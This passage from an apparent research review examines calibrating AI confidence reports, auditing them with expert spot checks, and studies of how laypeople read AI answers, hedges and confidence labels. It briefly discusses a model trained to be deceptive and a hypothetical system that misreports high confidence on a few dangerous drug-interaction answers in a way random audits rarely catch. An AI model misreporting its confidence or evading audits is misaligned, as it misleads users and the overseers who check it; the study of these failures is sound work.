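Some checks need no answer key when a question is asked. The simplest is agreement among repeated answers, which *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses as a training target. The paper found that agreement tracks correctness but stresses that it is not a probability of being right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with 99 questions per model. One model gave the same wrong answer in every sample for four of its nine errors, and another did so for two of its eight.

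A model's judgment of its own answer can also serve as a training target for its stated confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) asks the model whether its answer is correct and trains its stated confidence towards the probability it assigns to the token "True". Training used no labels and reduced ECE by 56–78% in four small models, but the researchers still needed labels to measure the improvement. If a model assigned a high probability to "True" for a wrong dose, this method would train it to state high confidence in that dose.

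Consistency checks can show that a set of confidence reports is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove the reports are accurate. Damani and colleagues found that even after RLCR, a model's confidence in incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question often added up to more than 100%.

Comparing different models provides more independent evidence. In *peer prediction*, a model's answer scores well if it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict other models' answers. Suppose the expert gives another model's answer a 25% chance, then 50% after seeing the answer being scored. The scored answer earns log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used these scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The new training restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert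 was about 60 times smaller.

The method's proof shows that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying if the others are honest. It assumes either that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that the pool is large and diverse. Even then, the method rewards models for reporting what they believe, so honest models that share a mistake would still agree on it. The method scores answers rather than stated confidence, so a developer would have to adapt it to train the latter.

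Other questions get an answer key later. A model can give a probability for an election result today, and the organisers of a forecasting contest can apply the Brier score after the vote. These scores build the kind of track record Goldman describes, but one that also covers the model's confidence, and no one can leak the right answer in advance. But if only the top forecaster wins a prize, giving extreme probabilities can be worth the risk, because they raise the chance of an unusually good score.

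GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast which conjectures it would solve, and the later results showed that it was overconfident. But good calibration on one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, as the 2026 tests on scientific mechanisms and feasibility showed. Good calibration on elections would therefore be weak evidence of good calibration on drug doses. A model may also be retired before a two-year forecast resolves.

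### Random expert audits

Experts can create a small answer key by checking a random sample of answers. If every answer has the same 5% chance of being checked and only checked answers are scored, the expected Brier penalty is a twentieth of its usual size, but stating the true probability still minimises it. The incentive applies to unchecked answers too, as long as the system can't predict which ones the experts will pick, but not to types of question that experts never check.

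An audit can also test a system that is already in use. In the 800-question example, the split report marked 500 answers "95%", and 475 of them were right. Suppose the system now also marks "95%" on 100 of the wrong answers it had marked "55%". Only 475 of the 600 answers marked "95%" are then right, or 79%. A reader who sends the other 200 to the expert gets, on average, 665 right answers instead of 760.

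If the label is accurate, an auditor who draws 30 of the 600 answers at random should find 1.5 errors on average. The actual average is 6.25. An auditor who flags the label at five or more errors would flag this system about 79% of the time, but would do so only about 1% of the time if 95% of the answers were right. So 30 expert checks are usually enough to expose the problem, but not to correct the label precisely, because six errors in 30 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%.

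The calculation assumes that the experts make no mistakes. If they were right only 60.8% of the time, like the specialists in *DeepFact*, and were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, they would mark about 12 of the 30 answers as wrong under an accurate label and about 13 under the false one, making the audit almost useless. Wen and colleagues add that persuasive errors can mislead developers who spot-check a model, like other evaluators. Auditors therefore need enough time and independent sources, and should ideally work out the answer before they see the system's.

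Random audits also often miss rare misreporting. Suppose the system is honest on 594 of the 600 answers but puts "95%" on six wrong answers to questions about dangerous drug interactions. A random sample of 30 has only a 27% chance of including any of the six, and the six raise the expected number of errors in the sample only from 1.5 to 1.8. The auditor would have to check about 235 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

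If the auditor knows which questions are dangerous, they can check all of those and sample the rest. This fails if the misreporting depends on something the auditor hasn't thought of, such as a particular manufacturer's name in the question. Even if one of the six answers turned up in the sample, it would look like one of the ordinary errors that a "95%" label allows.

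## Studies of how laypeople read AI answers and AI confidence

A developer can correct a confidence label that an audit shows to be misleading. The correction helps non-experts only if they notice the label, understand it roughly as the developer meant it, and doubt the answer more as a result. Many AI answers carry no label, so this section starts with what people do without one.

### Answers without a warning

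People may be less willing to say they don't know an answer once an AI has offered them one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. Some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

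In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored replies. In Study 1b, people without the AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time, and people with it did so 3% of the time.

The remaining studies added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know." Study 3 repeated this rule at every question, and Study 4 displayed the AI's reply automatically. The table gives results without and with the AI.

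| Study | "I don't know", without / with AI | Right answers, without / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Two of the 18 stored replies contained an answer the researchers accepted (a green turtle and a white football shirt), so a person who copied every reply would have scored about 11%. With no money at stake, participants who had the AI scored between 7% and 11%. As a group, they did about as well as that person would have, and much worse than people with no AI.

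Participants with the AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. When money was at stake, it was 38 without the AI and 74 with it. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, so it made sense for people who were 74% sure to answer, but they were overconfident. By that rule, participants with the AI in Study 3 would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

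People were more careful when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked the AI for help on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were right. In Study 4, where everyone saw the AI's reply, money doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overridden the reply. But even with money at stake, people who had the AI said "I don't know" at most 8% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was wrong almost every time, which separates the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of having a good one. They conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible use of a good tool. That is true of the tool they used, but participants had no obvious way to know how bad it was. They never saw the model's name, and many had probably used better ones. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet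 4.6, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. Given their past experience, participants may have been reasonable to trust the reply.

The design also can't show whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, because when nearly every reply is wrong, a person who distrusts all of them does about as well as one who can spot errors. The experiments provide little evidence of how often people are misled in ordinary use, where most answers to questions like these are now right.

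*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a more balanced design. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants saw a chatbot's answer beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

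Some people still accepted wrong answers and others still rejected right ones. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their own traits, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some participants checked everything, partly because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. To direct checking toward the answers most likely to be wrong, a confidence signal would have to get the first group to skip some answers and the second group to check a few.

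Among the ways participants checked answers, consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, while searching the web did not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may be due to who chose to consult a second AI, or to how independent that AI was of the first.

Tone affected trust without adding any information. In the same experiment, people agreed more with a wrong chatbot when its style was warm than when it was neutral. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even if its information was badly wrong. Liao and Sundar suggest that giving people ways to verify answers may restore some scepticism.

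### Confidence that people infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence people can pick up from the text of its answer when it gives no percentage. In the study, 301 people rated the chance that an AI's answer was right, for 40 questions each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the exam subjects.

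The researchers measured the models' confidence using token probabilities, which participants never saw. For an exam question, this was the probability of the chosen option relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

They then compared people's ratings with the models' confidence by measuring the difference in calibration error (the *calibration gap*) and the difference in AUROC (the *discrimination gap*). Both gaps were large when people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's ratings reached only 0.59 or 0.60, not far above chance. People also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

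Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone with a good sense of a model's usual accuracy would overestimate it on this set if they expected the usual mix, with many easy questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people found it so hard to tell which answers were wrong.

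People who felt knowledgeable about a topic didn't do much better either. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUROC of 0.60 on that topic, compared with 0.58 for those who expected less. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had a calibration error of about 0.29.

A second set of experiments varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in a long version, a short version and a version with only the answer and the confidence phrase. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions without an explanation had about nine.

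For all three models, people gave the lowest ratings to answers worded as "not sure" and the highest to those worded as "sure". But they also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them find errors (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare ones). A paragraph about body weight and dosing intervals might therefore make the parent more confident in the chatbot's dose without making them better at noticing a wrong one.

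To estimate the effect of matching the hedge to the model's actual confidence, Steyvers and colleagues set two confidence cut-offs and kept only the ratings of answers whose wording fitted: "not sure" below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the higher one. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings for all three models.

Participants in this experiment saw every style of wording regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers matched wording to confidence afterwards, by selecting which ratings to analyse, though their university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence. No participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged when it was unsure. People might have relied more on such a chatbot's hedges, or grown tired of them.

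In the exam experiments, participants also chose their own answer after reading the AI's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the AI on 39%, so overriding it lowered their accuracy. Accurate wording made them better at judging the AI's answers but didn't improve their own. This fits the override condition, since they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. They also had no expert to ask and no option to leave a question open.

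Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed explanations, so models learn to write them even when the answer is doubtful. The other is that once a model has written an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer. The second hypothesis is consistent with Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer more than correctness. But Steyvers and colleagues tested neither hypothesis, and the models they studied are now old. Their findings about length and hedges may have aged better, because they depend more on readers than on models.

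### What people take "85% confident" to mean

When an AI answer includes a confidence percentage, readers don't have to guess from its tone how sure the system is, but they still have to decide what the percentage refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) explored this through interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

The eight interviewees were American AI users aged 16 to 29. They looked at designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a drug's side effects, with one reply marked "85%" and another "30%". All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. The table lists the meanings that came up and what each would imply for the parent's question.

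| Possible meaning of "85% confident" | What a parent could conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | There is a 15% chance that the dose is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Most of the reply is right, but the dose may be in the part that isn't |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The dose is probably the source's, and the source may be wrong |
| Sources largely agree | Most of the sources the chatbot used give this dose |
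| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check the dose again |

Calibration concerns only the first meaning. A chatbot whose "85%" answers are right 85% of the time could still mislead a parent who thinks the number means the dose has passed a check. Several interviewees switched between meanings within an hour, so a short on-screen definition might not prevent the confusion. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them.

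Some interviewees said they would use confidence to decide how much research to do themselves, which is close to what decision theory recommends. The survey suggests that few people do this now. Of the 1,000 American adults surveyed, all of whom used AI at least monthly, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common. About 95% said they checked at least some answers, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

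About 45% of respondents were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues made such judgments, they did only slightly better than chance.

The experiment tested whether confidence labels change how accurate an answer seems. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot's reply for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions of the screenshot contained errors, such as a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol twice a day instead of 100 mg.

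Some people saw no indicator and some saw only sources. The others saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase in the reply. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The difference of only 0.15 points is statistically clear because the sample was so large. Even low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint. The four ways of showing confidence did not differ significantly in how accurate they made the answers seem.

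Whether an answer was correct changed people's ratings about as much as the confidence label did, even though the label carried no information. People who saw a label rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. If the two effects add up, which fits the lack of interaction between them, a wrong answer labeled high confidence and a right answer labeled low confidence would both score about 3.7.

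These ratings also allow a rough estimate of how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings were normally distributed, the difference between right and wrong answers would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55. This is slightly lower than Steyvers and colleagues' result for ordinary explanations, but the comparison is loose because each of Warren's participants rated only one answer.

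The small effect of confidence labels may be due to people ignoring the labels or being unsure what they meant. People may also have had little reason to pay attention, since they saw a static picture, made no decision and had nothing at stake. Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of the answer, but a person can rate two answers almost equally and look up only the one marked "30%". The labels' effect on checking could therefore be larger or smaller than their effect on ratings.

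The labels could not have helped anyone find errors in this experiment, because high confidence was as common on wrong answers as on right ones. Participants would have done best to ignore the labels, but they had no way to know that. If people responded this weakly to informative labels from a chatbot, most of the information would go unused.

Medical answers scored lower than the others, at 3.60 compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. This apparent caution applied to the right dose as well as the wrong one. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had less effect on medical answers, but their analysis of perceived accuracy doesn't show this clearly, since the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

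At the end, participants learned whether the answer had been right, which affected their trust far more than any indicator did. On a five-point scale, trust rose by about 0.5 points on average after a right answer and fell by about 1.4 after a wrong one. It fell further when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. People penalise overconfident human advisers in much the same way. The parent, however, would usually never learn whether the answer was right.

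### Phrases that people and models use differently

Developers could let models hedge in words instead of numbers, but then people and models need to mean the same thing by those words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models use such words in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They used earlier psychological research to compile the average probability that people attach to each of 115 words and phrases, such as 50% for "toss-up", with about 336 ratings per phrase.

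To find the corresponding values for a model, the researchers told it to include such phrases in its answers and marked the answers against an answer key. A program called VOCAL then assigned each phrase the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. The program penalises large differences between the numbers for similarly worded phrases, so its estimates for rare phrases also draw on data from similar ones. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions.

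| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People and GPT-4o use "sure" in roughly the same way, but the order of other phrases is reversed. A person would take "the dose is very likely 210 mg" as stronger than "I think the dose is 210 mg", but according to the fitted values, GPT-4o was more often right when it wrote "I think". Trusting every answer less wouldn't fix this, because readers would still put more trust in the phrase that is less often right.

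The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. A value of 0.00 for "likely" would mean that every such answer was wrong, which is implausible for a model that does well on science questions. It probably reflects a small number of examples or the way the researchers scaled the values. They used 300 questions from each question set to fit the numbers, which leaves few answers for most of the many phrases. The prompts also supplied a list of phrases, so GPT-4o may hedge differently without one.

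Duan and colleagues tested how much an ordinary reader could learn from a model's hedges. They scored each answer by the values that people attach to its hedging phrases, then checked how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so ordinary readings of these phrases carry some information. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, below the chance level of 0.5. On science questions, GPT-4o's hedges beat two standard methods that use token probabilities or repeated samples.

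Using the fitted values instead raised that AUROC to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for other models on the science questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. A developer could measure how often a model is right when it says "very likely" and show readers that number, or have the system choose a phrase that people would read correctly. Either approach requires an answer key for similar questions, and readers would still interpret the phrases differently. Duan and colleagues note that the meaning of such phrases varies between fields and cultures, so a particular parent may not read "very likely" as the average of 0.85.

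## Experiments that show uncertainty beside an answer

People can rate an answer as doubtful and still act on it, so a more direct test is to show them a warning and score their decisions. In most of these experiments, researchers choose questions that few participants can answer without help and prepare the AI's answers in advance, usually with half of them wrong. They randomly assign participants to different displays, such as a plain answer or the same answer with a percentage, and compare how many questions each group gets right.

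People also catch more errors if a warning makes them reject more answers, right and wrong alike, so their accuracy when the AI is right matters as much as their accuracy when it is wrong. If half the AI's answers are right, a useful signal has to raise people's accuracy on the wrong answers by more than it lowers their accuracy on the right ones.

### Hedges added at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-no questions about medicine and let them use any source. One group of 114 had no AI. The rest saw eight answers, four of which were right, that the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. A control group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not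 sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Accuracy | Reported using their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points compared with the control group. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The hedges were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones, so they did not help participants tell which answers to reject. They probably helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time. Anything that made participants rely less on the AI and more on their own research was therefore likely to help. This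 is another example of the override condition, since participants could find better answers by searching the web.

Kim and colleagues also separately analysed the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. In the control group, accuracy was 88.5% where the AI was right and 33.0% where it was wrong. People without the AI scored 77.9% and 64.7% on the same questions. The table shows the effect of hedges within the two groups that saw them. All these figures are estimates from fitted models, so they don't average exactly to the totals above.

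| Style of hedge | AI right, without / with hedge | AI wrong, without / with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% / 89.2% | 43.6% / 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% / 83.1% | 32.8% / 48.0% |

People in the first-person group corrected more errors than the control group even when an answer had no hedge (43.6% compared with 33.0%). Part of the effect therefore seems to be that people become more wary in general of a system whose answers often express doubt.

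Judging by these numbers, hedging every answer helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. If the AI is right with probability *p*, a first-person hedge on every answer changes people's accuracy by 8.4(1 − *p*) − 3.0*p* percentage points, which is positive only if *p* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten, hedging every answer with either kind of hedge would lower their accuracy.

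A perfect signal would hedge every wrong answer and no right one. If people reacted to it as they did to the random impersonal hedges, they would keep 94.8% of the right answers and correct 48.0% of the wrong ones. About 71% of their final answers would then be right, compared with 64% with no hedges, but they would still accept about half of the errors. People might react more strongly to hedges they had learned to trust, but they could not learn to trust these because they were random.

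First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the control group. Gaertig and Simmons had found a similar effect for human advisers who said they were "not sure".

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad. Participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy, and the researchers asked them not to use outside help.

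One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw uncertain words in colour, with tokens in red if their log probability was below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and in pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (about 61%). The last group saw an argument that never stated its conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

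These participants were not quite non-experts, since anyone can reason about a logic puzzle. But the puzzles were hard, and before seeing any advice, people answered 36% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. The next table covers LSAT answers that initially differed from the AI's.

| Display | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
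| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Unstated conclusion | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The reliance ratio is the share of helpful advice people followed divided by the share of harmful advice they followed, so it is 1 if they followed both equally often. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly, and the result (*p* = 0.04) is weak because the researchers tested several displays without correcting for multiple comparisons. Like the random hedges, the disclaimer could not have shown people which advice was wrong, since it was identical on every answer. It may have prompted them to reconsider questions they could partly work out.

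Highlighting made people resist more wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less correct advice, though that drop could be due to chance. This looks more like distrust than error detection. The ratio can hide the difference. Someone who followed 10% of the helpful advice and 4% of the harmful advice would score well, at 2.5, despite rejecting 90% of the helpful advice.

Final accuracy on the LSAT questions was 46.1%, with no significant difference between the displays. Participants would have scored about 50% by accepting all the advice, and 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Rejecting wrong advice often did not raise their score, because with five options their own answer was usually wrong too.

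No display improved the ratio on the bean-counting task. Highlighting reduced the share of helpful estimates that people adopted almost in full, from 47% to 30%. When the advice left out its final number, people resisted more of the bad estimates (43%, up from 15%) but moved towards fewer of the good ones (67%, down from 91%).

On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Of the individual groups, only the highlighting group showed a significant difference.

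Highlighting may have done badly partly because it carried little information. Bo and colleagues chose the answer that the advice would recommend, so low token probabilities may have reflected how GPT-4o worded an argument for that answer more than doubt about whether it was right.

### A percentage, a diagram or red words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty with the same AI answers. Nearly all of the 192 participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight yes-no questions adapted from the medical collection that Kim and colleagues had used, with a search panel and links beside each AI answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the AI answers, and four were wrong.

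One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and could set how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

| Display | Accuracy, all questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 65.7% | 82.7% | 48.3% |
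| One percentage | 61.7% | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 88.6% | 42.7% |

None of the displays changed overall accuracy significantly, and none raised accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. Highlighting words had the clearest effect on acceptance, increasing agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the shading reassured people. If a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look as if someone has checked it. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, highlighting appeared to make people more reluctant to follow advice, but those participants had already committed to their own answer.

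The uncertainty percentages on the screen were quite informative, although the researchers suggest that a poor signal could explain the result because language models are often overconfident. Three of the right answers had uncertainty scores of 7%, 21% and 52%, while the four wrong ones had 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which is an AUROC of 0.92. Even if the remaining right answer had the highest uncertainty of all, the AUROC for the full set would be 0.69. The wrong answers also showed little sign of overconfidence, since their average uncertainty was 65%.

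Taken literally, an uncertainty of 87% on a yes-no question means that the opposite answer is probably right. A guesser normally can't gain by overriding the AI, but could here because the AI was not giving the answer it rated most likely. A reader who reversed every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have scored at least five out of eight (63%) without any medical knowledge or searching. Participants who saw the percentages and could also search the web scored slightly lower.

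Participants may not have known what the percentages meant or had reason to believe them. One complained of not understanding "how the certainty was determined". Another thought the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answers. Eight questions are too few to show how well the signal would work in general, but in this experiment it contained information about errors and did not help people correct them.

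### Cues in the answer itself

Readers can notice signs that an answer is weak even without an added uncertainty signal, for example when it contradicts itself or cites a source that contradicts it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both cues with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

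| What came with the answer | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links raised accuracy in both cases, as a good signal should, but average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% people would have scored by always agreeing with Theta.

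Accuracy was so low on the wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. With only Theta's answer to go on, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%), because their own hunches were misleading.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. Spotting a contradiction took no special knowledge.

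When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% if it was consistent. They still accepted about 70% of the self-contradictory answers. With no explanation, they were right about 27% of the time, so the contradictions may have done little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. The comparison is also uncertain because it rests on three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

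Readers can spot other contradictions only if they know the vocabulary. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the AI wrongly answered that spironolactone is approved for acne in the United States. One source listed under the answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". A pharmacist would see the conflict, because "off-label" means that the regulator has not approved the drug for that use. A participant who didn't know the term might have taken the title as support.

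### What people do once warned

A warning that doesn't directly change anyone's mind can still be useful if it leads people to check wrong answers. The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some evidence that warnings prompt checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Because the hedges were random, the extra searches went to right and wrong answers alike.

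Displays that gave a score or percentage were better at directing searches toward the AI's errors. When participants saw a score for each step, Villavicencio and colleagues recorded web searches on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw a single percentage also reported more searching when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). With highlighted words or no signal, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

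But the step-by-step diagram reduced checking overall. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those without a signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more. The researchers think that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside verification. One participant skipped the search because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". But people who can't judge the steps can't use the diagram to verify the answer.

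In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only way to check an answer, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People clicked on about a quarter of the answers that had links, and no more often when Theta was wrong. On the questions Theta got wrong, those who clicked usually reached an accurate page but were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who clicks.

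Prompting people with a button may get more of them to check an AI's information. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people an AI health assistant with one of four designs: no verification tool, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the information, or a button that participants had to press before continuing. As McVerry describes the results, nearly half of those given the optional button checked the information. Trust fell only among people who used a button, not among those who saw only the icon.

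That result suggests that an action works better than a passive warning. But the assistant gave every participant false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, so general distrust would have looked like success, as in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. People who chose to press the optional button may also have been more sceptical from the start, although this doesn't apply to those who had to press it.

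Other recent studies measure how people feel after a warning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of asking chatbots for health information. It measured trust and how sure people felt about when to rely on a chatbot, but cautions that people who feel sure may not rely on one at the right times.

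### Whether looking something up counts as verification

A non-expert who looks up an answer gains information from outside the AI, but may not be able to tell whether that information settles the question. The group without AI in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much searching helps. Nearly all of them searched, and they were right on 64.7% of the questions the AI got wrong. Guesses on yes-no questions are right half the time, so we would expect that score if about 29% of people found the answer and the rest guessed.

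On the questions the AI got right, the same calculation suggests that about 56% found the answer. So the questions the AI got wrong were also harder to look up. People who check only the doubtful answers will therefore have less success with their searches than they would on questions in general.

One reason is that an AI and a person with a search engine can draw on the same misleading pages. For each question, Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched could therefore find several pages that agreed with the chatbot's mistake. In Goldman's terms, those pages were not independent witnesses. This may explain why searching the web did not predict higher accuracy in that study. The paper also cites experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false news articles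 became more likely to rate them as true.

Interpreting a source can be harder than finding one. Villavicencio and colleagues asked whether deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The AI wrongly said yes. A search will confirm that such pills raise the risk of clots, but that doesn't make clots common. Someone who reads only the warning would take it as support for the wrong answer. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being highly confident, yet got only half of the eight questions right.

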